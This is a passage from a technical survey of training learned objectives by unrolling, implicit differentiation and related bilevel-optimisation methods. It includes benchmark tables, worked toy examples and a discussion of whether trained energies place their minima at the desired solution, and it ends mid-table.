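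The third test was removing noise from photographs with a Fields of Experts model, an energy that adds up the responses of small learned filters. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB), where an increase of 3 dB means about half the squared error. With 24 filters and ten solver steps, the three unrolled methods had average PSNRs between 29.86 and 29.96 dB on five standard test images. The choice of solver hardly mattered, probably because the search started from the noisy image, which was already close to the answer.

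A second set of 68 photographs allows a comparison with earlier training methods for the same kind of model:

| Training method | Filters | Search at test time | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 24 | 2,500 gradient steps | 27.75 |
| Implicit differentiation | 24 | full minimisation | 27.86 |
| Random search over the weights | 13 | 4 gradient steps | 28.21 |
| Unrolling | 13 | 10 gradient steps | 28.31 |
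| Unrolling | 24 | 10 gradient steps | 28.39 |

The result for implicit differentiation comes from Samuel and Tappen, and unrolling beats it by half a decibel with the same number of filters. These are separate studies, so differences in training data and programs may explain part of the gap. The difference in training time is clearer. Unrolling took about 13 hours to train 13 filters, against an estimated 12 days for the random search on a similar computer. In the time unrolling took to train 24 filters, Domke's own version of implicit differentiation trained only 14, and its training loss sometimes rose when he added a filter. Domke notes that none of these results were competitive with the best noise removal of the time.

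### Deep energies

Domke's energies were simple formulas with learned parameters. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* tested whether unrolling also works when the energy is a neural network. The first task was removing noise from Kinect sensor depth images. Belanger and colleagues trained on crops from 200 images of one scene and tested on 5,500 images of other scenes. The best earlier method of this type, which unrolls a more sophisticated solver on a simpler energy, had reached 36.3 dB.

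| Energy | Training | Steps | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filters | basic unrolling | 20 | 36.4 |
| Learned filters | unrolling with averaged loss and learned step sizes | 20 | 37.3 |
| Learned filters | unrolling | 3 | 37.6 |
| Learned filters | margin loss | – | 37.7 |
| Deep network | unrolling | 20 | 40.3 |
| Deep network | unrolling | 3 | 40.4 |
| Deep network | margin loss | – | 38.7 |

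The training remedies account for roughly 1 dB of the total gain of about 4 dB, and the deep network for roughly 3 dB. Using 3 steps instead of 20 adds 0.3 dB for the filters and 0.1 dB for the deep network. This shows that the longer search was unnecessary here, but the differences are too small to show that short searches are better in general.

Training with the margin loss requires searching for a wrong answer whose energy is too low. If the search misses that answer, the gradient is zero and training does not correct the error. The filter energy is convex, so the search is reliable, and margin training does slightly better than unrolling. The deep energy is not convex, so the inner loop cannot reliably find the true minimum, and unrolling does better by 1.7 dB.

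Belanger and colleagues also trained a direct network with a similar structure, which reached 37.0 dB. The learned objective had less than half the direct network's squared error, a much stronger result than the 1.3% in the optical flow test. However, each gradient step runs forwards and backwards through the network, so three steps are a much deeper calculation than the direct network's single pass. A deeper direct network might have closed some of the gap.

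The second task was semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. In "I want to buy a car", "I" is both the one who wants and the one who buys. The labels restrict one another, since two overlapping phrases cannot both be arguments of the same verb. The energy combined a score for each label, a network that takes all the labels as input, and hand-written terms with learned weights for such restrictions. The solver took ten steps.

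On newspaper text similar to the training data, the energy reached an F1 score of 80.7, against 80.0 for a baseline that scored each label separately and enforced the restrictions afterwards. This gain did not carry over to text from a different source, where the energy scored 69.4 and the baseline 69.9. Earlier systems that took the restrictions into account during training scored higher on that text, at 71.2 and 71.3. Belanger and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the network that connects the labels adds many parameters.

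The learned energy scored 80.7 with either an elaborate method for enforcing the restrictions or simple rules, while the baseline scored 80.0 with the elaborate method and 79.7 with the rules. This is a clear sign that the energy had learned the restrictions. The hand-written terms contributed to this result. With a margin loss, the energy did not beat the baseline.

Belanger and colleagues also tried energies that are convex in x by construction, which rules out false local minima. The usual way to ensure convexity is to forbid negative weights in parts of the network. On role labelling, this restriction lowered the score by only 0.4 points, to 80.3. On depth images they could not get reasonable results, because a filter that detects edges needs negative weights to subtract one pixel from another.

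### Do the derivatives converge?

Unrolling computes the derivative of x_N, the solver's output after N steps. This is the right derivative for the outer loop if the deployed system always runs the same N steps. If the minimum itself should lie at the desired solution, the outer loop should use the derivative of x* instead. Under suitable conditions, the derivative of x_N converges to that of x* as N grows, but the two may still differ after a moderate number of steps.

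Take the objective E_θ(x) = ½θx² − x, whose minimum is at x* = 1/θ. At θ = 1, the minimum is at 1 and its derivative with respect to θ is −1. Starting from x_0 = 11 with γ = 0.1, gradient descent gives:

| Steps n | Distance from x_n to the minimum | Derivative of x_n with respect to θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.49 | −4.53 |
| 50 | 0.05 | −1.28 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | −1.003 |

The candidate gets closer to the minimum with every step, but after ten steps the derivative is further from −1 than at the start. This is because θ changes both where the minimum is and how fast the search approaches it, and far from the minimum the effect on speed is larger.

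Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named this behaviour in *The Curse of Unrolling* and worked out how long it lasts for quadratic objectives. If the curvatures lie between ℓ and L, the step size that reaches the minimum fastest can make the derivative worse for about L/ℓ steps. Any step size below √2/L avoids the rise but slows later convergence. This guarantee assumes that the slope at the starting guess does not depend on θ. The example above breaks that assumption, so it shows the rise even with a small step. Scieur and colleagues found the same two phases in experiments with logistic regression, whose objective is not quadratic.

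Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020) gave the general bound earlier, in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*. They assumed that each step multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most q, where q is below 1. The error in the derivative after N steps then stays below a sum of terms proportional to q^N and N·q^N. Both kinds of term eventually shrink, but N·q^N can grow at first because N rises faster than q^N falls. In *Automatic Differentiation of Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Updates*, Mehmood and Ochs (2024) proved convergence under similar conditions for solvers whose step size changes from step to step.

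Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving the early steps out of the backward sweep helps. In the example, differentiating all 50 steps gives −1.28, while differentiating only the last 30 gives −1.13, which is closer to −1 and takes less memory. The time saved can be used for more solver steps. If a step of the sweep takes three times as long as a solver step, 800 solver steps with a sweep over the last 400 take as long as 500 solver steps with a full sweep.

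They also recommend starting each search from the solution found before the last weight update, since a start near the minimum largely skips the bad phase. This suits tasks that solve the same inner problem repeatedly. A learned objective is used on many different problems, so training would have to store a solution for each one, and a new problem after training has no earlier solution. A direct network can supply the starting guess instead.

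These bounds apply to a deep energy only with reservations, because they assume a single end point and a deep energy may have many local minima. The theory can still hold near one of these minima, but a search of three or ten steps may never get that close. An exact derivative can also be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard model training, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful until the team changed the training procedure to make its result vary more smoothly.

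## Can the gradient be found from the solution alone?

Unrolling uses every point from x_0 to x_N. An exact minimiser x* is the same whichever path the solver took to it, so how it changes with the weights depends only on the shape of E around x*. Implicit differentiation calculates this change at x* without using the solver's earlier points.

### The formula

At x* the gradient of the objective in x is zero, and it stays zero as the weights change and the minimum moves with them:

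∇_x E_θ(x*(θ), a) = 0

The left-hand side depends on θ in two ways. New weights change the slope at a fixed point, at the rates in the matrix of mixed derivatives M. Moving x* changes the slope too, at the rates in the Hessian H. The two effects have to cancel, which gives

dx*/dθ = −H⁻¹Mᵀ,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. By the chain rule, the outer gradient is then

dL/dθ = −M H⁻¹ ∇_x L(x*, t).

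In the worked example at θ = 1, the minimum is at x* = 2, H is 1, M is −2 and the slope of the outer loss with respect to x is 2 − 6 = −4. The formula gives 2 · (−4) = −8. Direct differentiation gives the same result, because x* = 2θ and so L = ½(2θ − 6)², whose derivative at θ = 1 is −8.

By the implicit function theorem, this calculation is valid when E has continuous second derivatives and H is invertible at x* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022, *Beyond backpropagation*). For small changes in θ, there is then exactly one smooth path of zero-gradient points through x*, and if x* is a minimum, nearby points on the path are minima too.

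The formula does not involve the solver, so it also works with solvers that automatic differentiation cannot handle. But it cannot be used to train the solver's starting guess or step size, because x* does not depend on them.

### Solving the linear system

The formula contains an inverse, but one product is enough. *VertAX*, a 2026 program that fits mechanical models of tissue, offers two equivalent ways to organise the calculation. Working out dx*/dθ first takes one linear system per weight. Starting from the outer loss takes only one system in total: solve

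H v = ∇_x L(x*, t)

for the vector v, then multiply to get dL/dθ = −M v.

The conjugate gradient method solves this system without ever forming H. It relies on the fact that v minimises the quadratic function ½vᵀHv − vᵀ∇_x L if all the curvatures in H are positive. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the inner loop until the gradient of E is close to zero.
2. Start from v = 0 and compute the residual ∇_x L − Hv, which shows how far v is from solving the system.
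3. Move v along a direction that combines the residual with the previous direction, chosen so that the new step does not undo the earlier ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, without resetting v, until the residual is small.
5. Multiply the result by −M.

Each round needs one product of H with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The number of rounds needed depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. According to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), the error after K rounds shrinks like (1 − 1/√κ)^K, and like (1 − 1/κ)^K for plain gradient descent on the same system. At κ = 100, fifty rounds reduce the first factor to 0.005 and the second to 0.6.

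| Method | Work after the search | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | N steps of the backward sweep | N points |
| Implicit differentiation, conjugate gradients | K products with the Hessian | one point and a few vectors of the same size |
| Implicit differentiation, direct solution | about n³ operations for n entries in x | one point and the full Hessian |

Finding the gradient from the solution alone certainly saves memory, but it may not save time. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) warns that the linear system may need many Hessian products, each of which takes a lot of computation when the network is large, and Domke found the method much slower overall than a short unrolled search. The method makes most sense when the search is very long. *Physically Interpretable Basin Selection in Discrete-Variable Origami Design* (2026) uses it because folding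 one simulated sheet takes tens of thousands of solver steps.

When the curvature is very uneven, rounding errors can also build up and make conjugate gradients very inaccurate. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) reports sudden jumps in the error on small neural networks and replaces the method with a Nyström approximation, which estimates the Hessian from a sample of its columns.

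### When the search has not finished

In the worked example, the solver stops at x_2 = 1.5, where the formula gives 2 · (1.5 − 6) = −9. The gradient is −8 for the exact minimum and −6.75 for the two-step procedure, so the formula matches neither.

The backward sweep shows where the difference comes from. It added −4.5 and −2.25, one term for each solver step. The implicit formula continues this series with −1.125, −0.5625 and so on, for steps that the solver never took, giving a total of −9. If the solver had reached x* = 2, the series would have been −4, −2, −1 and so on, which adds up to −8. Implicit differentiation is thus equivalent to unrolling infinitely many solver steps that all stay at one point, and it is correct only if that point is the minimum.

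Here only the size of the gradient is wrong, but with more variables its sign can be wrong as well. Suppose x has two entries, both with their minimum at θ = 1, and the desired solution is (0, 1.5). The first entry has converged. The second lies in a shallow direction and has covered only a tenth of the way from 0, so the search stops at (1, 0.1). With the squared-error loss L = ½‖x − t‖², the three gradients are:

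- at the exact minimum (1, 1): 1 + (1 − 1.5) = 0.5
- for the search as it ran: 1 + 0.1 · (0.1 − 1.5) = 0.86
- from the implicit formula at (1, 0.1): 1 + (0.1 − 1.5) = −0.4

Using the formula would raise θ, while using either correct gradient would lower it. Shaban and colleagues note that, in general, the formula is not guaranteed to give a direction that reduces the outer loss when the solution is approximate.

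Zucchet and Sacramento present a bound on the error in the outer gradient when the curvature of E stays above some positive number in every direction. If the search ends close enough to x*, this error is at most proportional to δ + δ′, where δ is the distance from the search's endpoint to x* and δ′ is the error in v.

δ can't be computed during training because x* is unknown, but the gradient of E gives an estimate. *A Validation-Driven Bilevel Optimization Method for Mesh-Free PDE Solvers* (2026) proves that near a minimum, the distance to it is at most the length of the gradient divided by half the smallest curvature there. If that curvature is 0.001, a gradient of length 0.001 still allows a distance of 2. A stopping rule that is strict enough for a sharply curved objective can therefore be far too loose for a flat one, and training changes the curvature.

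### Where the formula breaks down

Zucchet and Sacramento illustrate a singular Hessian with E_θ(x) = x⁴ − θx². For negative θ there is one minimum, at 0. For positive θ there are two, at ±√(θ/2), and 0 is a local maximum. At θ = 0, where the single minimum splits into two, the Hessian is zero, so the theorem does not apply. For small positive θ the theorem does apply, but the derivative of the positive minimum with respect to θ grows as θ approaches 0, from 2.5 at θ = 0.02 to 25 at θ = 0.0002. A training run that comes near the split can therefore take a huge step.

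The minimum can move smoothly with θ even when the Hessian there is zero. For example, the objective (x − θa)⁴ has its only minimum at x = θa, but H and M are both zero there, so the formula becomes 0/0. Pure ReLU networks are a worse case because their Hessian is zero on every linear piece.

A flat valley has infinitely many minimisers. For (x_1 + x_2 − θ)² they form a line, and the starting guess determines where on the line the search ends. One remedy is to choose a minimiser by a fixed rule, such as taking the one closest to the origin, and differentiate that choice. This replaces H⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse, which inverts H across the valley and ignores the direction along it. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) describes conditions under which this works even though H is singular. In the example, the chosen point is (θ/2, θ/2), and each entry moves by ½ per unit of θ. The energy in the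 origami study has valleys of this kind because turning or shifting the whole sheet leaves it unchanged, so the study removes those movements from the Hessian before inverting it.

Another problem is that the starting equation only requires a zero gradient, which also holds at maxima and at saddle points, where the objective curves up in some directions and down in others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*. In the notation used here, the objective is ¼x⁴ − ½θx² and the outer loss is (θ − 2)² + x². At θ = 2, x = 0, the gradient in x is zero and the outer loss is 0, the lowest possible value. But x = 0 is a local maximum of the objective, and a search from almost any other start ends at ±√2, where the outer loss is 2. If x must be a minimum of the objective, the best choice is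 θ = 1.5, with an outer loss of 1.75. Zhang and colleagues tested four earlier methods on this problem, and all converged to false solutions.

Constraints affect the gradient once the solution reaches them. If the worked example also requires x ≤ 5, the solution moves by 2 per unit of θ until θ = 2.5 and then stays at 5. For θ > 2.5 the true derivative is 0, but the unconstrained formula still gives 2. At θ = 2.5 the solution has a kink, with a derivative of 2 on the left and 0 on the right.

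The solution can also jump as θ changes. Minimising θx for x between −1 and 1 gives x* = −1 if θ is positive and x* = 1 if it is negative. The derivative of x* is zero on both sides of θ = 0, so the outer gradient does not reflect the jump between them. This objective is convex, and *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that convexity alone does not prevent a discontinuous outer problem. When the objective has several minima, the solution also jumps if a change in θ leads the solver to a different one. The formula describes only how each minimum moves, so it cannot be used to predict which one the solver will reach.

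### The trust-region repair

Samuel and Tappen used the formula in 2009 to train an image model. In *Fixing Implicit Derivatives*, Russell, Toso and Campbell (2019) proposed a more stable version, after rederiving the original formula from Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the objective and jumps to the parabola's lowest point. After a tiny change in the weights, one Newton step from the old minimum lands almost exactly on the new one, and the step per unit change in the weights gives dx*/dθ.

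If the objective is nearly flat, that step can be enormous. A trust-region method limits it by adding a constant λ to every curvature:

dx*/dθ ≈ −(H + λI)⁻¹Mᵀ

Russell and colleagues add λ = 0.1 to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it, and use this value throughout. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a local minimum, so the inverse can magnify the mixed derivatives at most tenfold. For x⁴ − θx² at θ = 0.0002, adding λ reduces the computed derivative of the positive minimiser with respect to θ from 25 to about 0.2.

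The repair makes the derivative stable but less accurate, since 0.2 is less than a hundredth of the true value. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 91% of its derivative, but one with curvature 0.01 keeps only 9%. For (x − θa)⁴, the repaired formula gives exactly zero at the minimum, so training would stop even though the minimum moves in proportion to θ. The right λ also depends on the scale of E, which is arbitrary for a learned objective. Setting λ to 0.1 needed no tuning in their tasks, but this does not show that it is a safe default for a deep energy.

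Their first application combines the boxes that 72 tracking programs propose around an object in a video. The energy for a corner of the final box is a sum of 72 dips, one at each proposed position. Training adjusts the dips' widths, their importance over time, and corrections for boxes of the wrong size. The score is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

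| Method | Random split of frames | Random split of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tracker | 0.530 | 0.464 |
| Median of all 72 | 0.428 | 0.446 |
| Learned energy, original formula | did not converge | did not converge |
| Learned energy, λ = 0.1 | 0.565 | 0.496 |

The split by videos is the better test, because neighbouring frames of one video look alike. A single tracker has less information than a method that uses all 72, so the median is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 0.05. The original formula failed on the same energy, which is good evidence for the repair. Russell and colleagues could sometimes make the original formula converge by stopping early and choosing step sizes carefully, but the solutions were worse.

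The second application reconstructs human poses in three dimensions. With several cameras, training reduced the average joint error of an earlier hand-tuned method from 52.8 to 46.1 millimetres, slightly better than the nearest competitor at 47.8. With one camera, the error fell from 88.4 to 76.1 millimetres, but an existing direct network had already reached 62.9. The inner problem here is a well-posed quadratic one that does not need λ, so these results support learning the energy but are not evidence for adding λ. They also show the benefit of having a gradient, since training 6,648 parameters took about 120 core hours, while trying ten values for each of just two parameters would have taken 500.

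Shankar (2023) takes a different view of large gradients in *Implicit Training of Inference Network Models for Structured Prediction*. He uses implicit gradients to train an energy network, while an inner loop fits a second network to predict the answer. He argues that a badly conditioned Hessian should produce a large gradient, because this pushes the energy towards a landscape that suits the predictor. But a large gradient only shows that the inner solution is sensitive to the energy network's weights. Following it reduces the outer loss, but the formula doesn't ensure that the landscape becomes easier to search.

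### Differentiating only the last steps

The gradient can be approximated with less computation by running the whole search but backpropagating through only the last step, treating x_{N−1} as a constant. In the worked example this gives −4.5, which has the right sign and is two thirds the size of the full two-step gradient. This method doesn't require solving a linear system, and it needs little extra code because standard libraries can block gradients through the earlier steps.

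Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter analyse the error in *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*. If each solver step again shrinks distances between candidates by a factor of at most q < 1, the error in the derivative of the solution is at most

qB/(1 − q) + C‖x_{N−1} − x*‖,

where B limits how strongly θ affects a single step and C limits how much that effect varies with x. More solver steps shrink the second term but not the first. In the worked example q = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 0, so the bound is 1. The actual error is also 1, because the last step gives a derivative of 1 and the minimum moves at a rate of 2.

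For Newton's method, q approaches zero near the minimum, so the approximation becomes almost exact. In a test on logistic regression, it matched implicit differentiation to within 10⁻¹². For gradient descent on a badly conditioned objective, q is close to one, and at q = 0.99 the first term alone is 99 times B.

Going back K steps instead of one reduces this error. If the solver in the worked example has converged, one step gives −4, three give −7 and five give −7.75, approaching −8. Shaban and colleagues prove that when the smallest curvature α is positive, the error shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γα)^K for small enough γ. With γα = 0.5, seven steps bring this factor below 1%, but with γα = 0.01 that takes about 460 steps.

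More surprisingly, they also prove that even K = 1 can lead training to a point where the exact outer gradient is zero. For this to hold, the outer loss must not depend directly on θ, and the loss in the bilevel formula does not. The search must also be long enough, its steps small enough, and the objective curved upwards around the solution. Finally, the weights must be able to shift all entries of x independently, which requires at least as many weights as entries. For a whole training set, the entries of all its solutions count together, so a large data set can easily violate this condition.

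In their experiments x stands for the weights of a classifier rather than an answer, but the bilevel structure is the same. One task was to learn which of 5,000 handwritten digits had wrong labels, with 100 inner steps. Backpropagation through all 100 steps gave a test accuracy of 88.33%, through five steps 88.05%, and through one step 87.50%. With five steps or one, the exact gradient did not go to zero. This is expected because there were fewer weights to learn than entries in x.

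The other main test was recognising characters from a single example of each, with 50 inner steps. After 5,000 updates, full backpropagation reached 95.8% accuracy at 2.2 seconds per update, and the one-step version reached 95.6% at 0.4 seconds. With 15,000 updates, the one-step version reached 97.7% in little more than half the time full backpropagation took for 5,000. In this task, the less accurate gradient gave better results for the same computing time.

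Shaban and colleagues recommend conjugate gradients when the exact minimiser is available. When it isn't, they see an advantage in the truncated sweep, because it follows steps the solver actually took. The second case is probably more relevant to a deep energy with a short search.

### Convex optimisation layers

The assumptions behind the formula largely hold when the inner problem is a quadratic programme,

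minimise ½xᵀQx + qᵀx subject to Ax = b and Gx ≤ h,

where q is now a vector and all curvatures in Q are positive. If any x satisfies the constraints, there is exactly one minimiser, and standard solvers find it quickly and precisely. OptNet, introduced by Amos and Kolter in 2017, uses such a programme as a layer of a neural network. Earlier layers can supply its coefficients, and the backward pass differentiates the optimality conditions, including the constraints that hold with equality. Later systems extended this to other convex problems.

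The box constraint from the toy tasks fits this form. Entries inside the box have a derivative of 1 with respect to a, and clipped entries have a derivative of 0. The derivative is undefined only at the kinks at −1 and 1. The limitation, again, is that the objective can have only one minimum.

### Recent results for non-convex objectives

Research since 2025 has tried to give guarantees without assuming convexity. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) study an intermediate class in *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*. Roughly, the inner objective may have many minima and saddle points, but the Hessian must be invertible at each of them, so that each moves smoothly with θ. Typical objectives built from polynomial formulas satisfy this condition on separate regions of θ. The example x⁴ − θx² satisfies it for negative θ and for positive θ, but not at θ = 0.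 Bolte and colleagues show that taking several inner steps and then one outer step acts as a biased gradient method.

Other work changes the problem. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) minimises a smoothed substitute for the outer objective and proves convergence under weak assumptions, but the guarantee applies to the substitute. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) allows a convex inner problem to have several minimisers. "Optimistic" means that the one with the lowest outer objective is chosen. This is a poor fit for a learned objective, because after training there is no desired solution t on which to base the choice.

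Zhang and colleagues handle saddle points with an algorithm called PROBE. Whenever the gradient of the inner objective becomes small, PROBE gives x a random push and continues the descent. If the objective then hardly falls, the point is probably close to a local minimum. To compute the outer gradient, PROBE solves (H + μI)v = ∇_x L by conjugate gradients. This resembles the trust-region repair, except that μ shrinks towards zero during training. At a minimum whose smallest curvature is μ_0, the error from adding μI is at most proportional to μ/μ_0², so it tends to zero as μ shrinks, provided μ_0 > 0.

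PROBE's measure of error combines the squared outer gradient with the inner tolerance. With high probability, this measure falls at a rate of T^(−2/5) over T weight updates, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 300 times as many updates. The number of inner steps per update must also grow, roughly as the 8/5 power of the number of updates, so the same reduction takes about three million times as many inner steps in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and PROBE may be much faster in practice.

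The proof assumes that every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature, that the outer loss has a bounded slope, and that there is no noise from sampling batches. Squared error has a bounded slope only if x stays within a bounded region, and ordinary network training does sample batches. The guarantee covers only some local minimum, which may not be the lowest. PROBE continues each inner search from the previous solution. A new problem has no previous solution, so its search may reach a different minimum.

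In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose how much weight to give each of several data sets when fine-tuning a language model with three billion parameters. PROBE reached a lower outer loss in less time than four other methods, two of which failed to converge. Without the random pushes, the search found points that scored better on the inner objective but had a higher outer loss.

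## Does the trained objective have its minimum at the desired solution?

The trained objective does not necessarily have its minimum at the desired solution. The outer loss depends on where the inner search stops, so if the search stops early, the minimum has to lie beyond the desired solution for the search to end there. In the running example, training with two inner steps gives θ = 4. Two steps from x_0 = 0 then end at the desired solution, 6, but a third step moves on to 7 and full minimisation ends at 8. Training on the exact minimiser would give θ = 3 and put the minimum at 6, but two steps would then reach only 4.5.

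The gap between the trained objective's minimum and the desired solution closes as the solver converges. Training with ten solver steps of size 0.5 gives θ ≈ 3.003, which is almost right. With ten steps of size 0.1, it gives θ ≈ 4.61, which puts the objective's minimum at 9.21.

A neural network is more flexible than this quadratic, and its energy may have no minimum. Suppose the solver takes ten steps of size 0.1 from x_0 = 0, and the energy is E(x,a) = −f(a)·x, where f(a) is the right answer. The gradient is −f(a) everywhere, so each step adds a tenth of f(a), and the tenth step lands on the answer. The outer loss is zero, but the energy keeps decreasing past the answer, and 20 steps would give twice the right answer. Such a network computes the answer directly and encodes it in the slope of the energy.

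### A regression test

*The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2020) used these solver settings to learn the function t = a·sin(a) for a between 0 and 2π, with the squared error after ten steps as the outer loss. Since a and x are single numbers, the whole energy surface can be plotted. The predictions matched the curve, but the surface had no minimum along it. Changing the number of steps after training quickly made the predictions unreasonable.

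They then trained the same kind of energy with a different solver. The cross-entropy method looks for low points by sampling instead of following the gradient. In this test it worked as follows:

1. Draw 100 candidates from a normal distribution.
2. Compute the energy of each and keep the ten lowest.
3. Fit a new normal distribution to those ten.
4. After ten rounds, return the mean of the last distribution.

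Step 2 makes an all-or-nothing selection, so it has no useful derivative. Amos and Yarats replaced it with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to ten and change smoothly with the energies, so backpropagation can run through all ten rounds. A temperature parameter sets how soft the selection is, and as the temperature approaches zero, the method approaches the original.

Training with the sampler reached the same loss as with gradient descent, but the learned surface had minima around the curve. Amos and Yarats attribute this to the samples, which cover a wider area and have to close in on a minimum. A second reason is probably that choosing the ten lowest candidates depends only on their order, so a steeper slope does not carry the search further, and an endless slope can no longer substitute for a minimum. The soft version of this selection weakens the protection somewhat. Amos and Yarats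 warn that training can also overfit to the sampler's settings, in less obvious ways.

*NOVAS* reruns the test, based on code that Amos had shared, with a third solver, adaptive stochastic search. This solver also draws samples, but it gives every candidate a weight that rises exponentially as its energy falls, and moves the mean towards the weighted average. Because these weights are already smooth, it avoids the small additional optimisation problem that the differentiable cross-entropy method has to solve for every training example in every round. *NOVAS* also backpropagates through the last round only, on the grounds that the starting point is an arbitrary guess and tracing gradients back to it gains nothing.

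Unrolled gradient descent again reached a very low loss with a wrong energy surface, and its error grew when the number of steps changed. The two samplers, the cross-entropy method and adaptive stochastic search, both produced the right surface and still worked after that change, although the cross-entropy method needed more rounds to reach the same loss. Adaptive stochastic search without unrolling was about five times faster than the unrolled cross-entropy method. When it was unrolled too, it took about as long as unrolled gradient descent.

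Sodhi (2022) used the same function in *An energy-based perspective on learning observation models*. The energies trained by unrolling again had no distinct minimum at the true curve, and their shape varied with the number of unrolled steps.

All three tests use one function of one variable. They show that the failure can happen with an ordinary network and ordinary settings, but not how common it is in larger problems. *SKG in Practice* (2026) describes a larger example, a model that predicts trajectories with the help of a learned energy. At the true state, the gradient of that energy has a length of about 317 and some of the curvatures are negative, so the true state is not even a local minimum. The model still works because a separate network, the decoder, translates the energy's actual minima into predictions.

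### Several minima

Training on the exact minimiser would avoid this problem, but a non-convex objective may not have a unique minimiser. For example, the energy (x² − 9)² has minimisers at 3 and −3. If the desired solution is 3, the squared error is 0 at x = 3 and 36 at x = −3, so the bilevel formula does not assign a single outer loss to the weights that produce this energy.

Adding a small tilt θx to break the tie doesn't help much. The lowest point is then unique except at θ = 0, but it jumps from near 3 to near −3 as θ rises through zero, and the outer loss jumps with it. There is also no practical way to make sure a search has found the lowest point in a high-dimensional landscape.

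If the starting guess, step size and number of steps are fixed, x_N is well defined as a single point for every θ and a, and it changes smoothly with θ if the energy is smooth. For the energy (x² − 9)² with steps of size 0.01, a start at 1 leads to 3 and a start at −1 leads to −3. Amos and Yarats similarly say that an explicit procedure makes the problem well defined but biases the gradients and may cause overfitting to the solver's settings. The weights then describe an objective only together with that solver.

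### If the solver never changes

Arguably, the minimum need not be at the desired solution if the same solver runs in training and in use. In the running example, two steps give 6, which is what the user wanted. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* took this position, and its three-step search beat a comparable direct network at cleaning up depth images.

Stopping early can even be an advantage. In *Learning Variational Models with Unrolling and Bilevel Optimization*, Brauer, Breustedt and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training on a problem simple enough to solve with formulas. The instance a is a clean signal t plus random noise, both with n entries, and the objective is

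E_R(x,a) = ½‖x − a‖² + ½‖Rx‖².

The learned matrix R has k rows, so it can penalise at most k independent directions of x. In the other directions, the exact minimiser returns the noisy data unchanged. N steps of gradient descent from zero, with step size γ, instead multiply the data there by 1 − (1 − γ)^N. This factor is 0.75 for two steps of size 0.5. Stopping early therefore removes some noise that remains in the exact minimiser, and the step size determines how much.

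Brauer and colleagues derive the lowest expected error for both methods when the signal's entries are all equal. By their formulas, unrolling lowers the error by about 29% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, but by only 0.5% if it is 0.1. These figures assume n = 500, k = 250, a signal with a mean square of 1, and an even number of steps with the best step size. In this setting the exact method also has no best R, because the error keeps falling as the penalties grow without limit, whereas two gradient steps can cancel a noisy direction completely with a finite penalty.

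With the best step size, the lowest error is the same for every even number of steps N. A test on noisy speech recordings, cut into pieces of 320 samples, partly confirmed this. With a learned step size, the error fell over the first few values of N and then levelled off, whereas with a fixed one it eventually rose again. The learned step size was never worse and usually better. The formulas also predict a difference between odd and even N, which the test did not show. Brauer and colleagues suspect that the best solutions for odd N lie in steep, narrow minima that training rarely reaches.

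This supports the reply, but the advantage over exact training comes from a restricted objective. When k = n, R can penalise every direction, and both methods can get equally close to the best possible linear result. A deep energy is far more flexible than this R, so there is less reason to expect it to need an unfinished search to compensate for what it cannot express. More generally, the step size should be trained along with the other parameters.

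### Where a misplaced minimum causes errors

The reply fails when someone uses the objective differently from how it was trained, and three of the gains that supporters of learned objectives hope for require such use.

The most obvious case is running the solver for longer. At θ = 4, every step after the second makes the answer worse, so extra computation on a hard problem does harm. A faster solver has the same problem. Newton's method jumps in a single step to 8, which minimises the energy but isn't the desired solution.

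Adding noise to the solver can also expose the problem. *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (2022) shows this for energies that generate images of handwritten digits. These models learn by sampling and have no bilevel loss, but the same effect applies to bilevel learning. At the usual noise level, the searches end at various digits. With more noise they can escape shallow minima, and in one model every search then ended at a 9, wherever it had started. All digits should have been about equally likely, so the landscape was wrong, although this did not show at the usual noise level.

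Adding a term to the energy can move the search's answer away from the desired solution, even when the term has its minimum there. Suppose a user of the running example knows from another source that the answer is near 6 and adds ½(x − 6)². At θ = 4, two steps on the old energy end at 6, but two steps on the sum end at 7, because the old energy has its minimum at 8 and the sum has its minimum halfway between 6 and 8. At θ = 3, adding the same term moves the two-step answer from 4.5 to 6. Robotics often needs such sums. For example, Sodhi's robot arm estimates the position of the objects it pushes by combining a learned model of touch with terms for physics and geometry.

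The last case is using the energy to score candidate answers. At θ = 4 the right answer has an energy of 2 and the wrong answer 8 has an energy of 0, so choosing the candidate with the lower energy gives the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use the energy to select among several finished searches, and their accuracy is close to that of always choosing a correct candidate when there is one. But they train the landscape for this purpose, and they note that a search can still converge to a false minimum.

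### Remedies and their costs

The running example shows how much some changes to the training help. Each row gives the θ with the lowest average outer loss with a step size of 0.5.

| Training | θ | Minimum of E | Two steps from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
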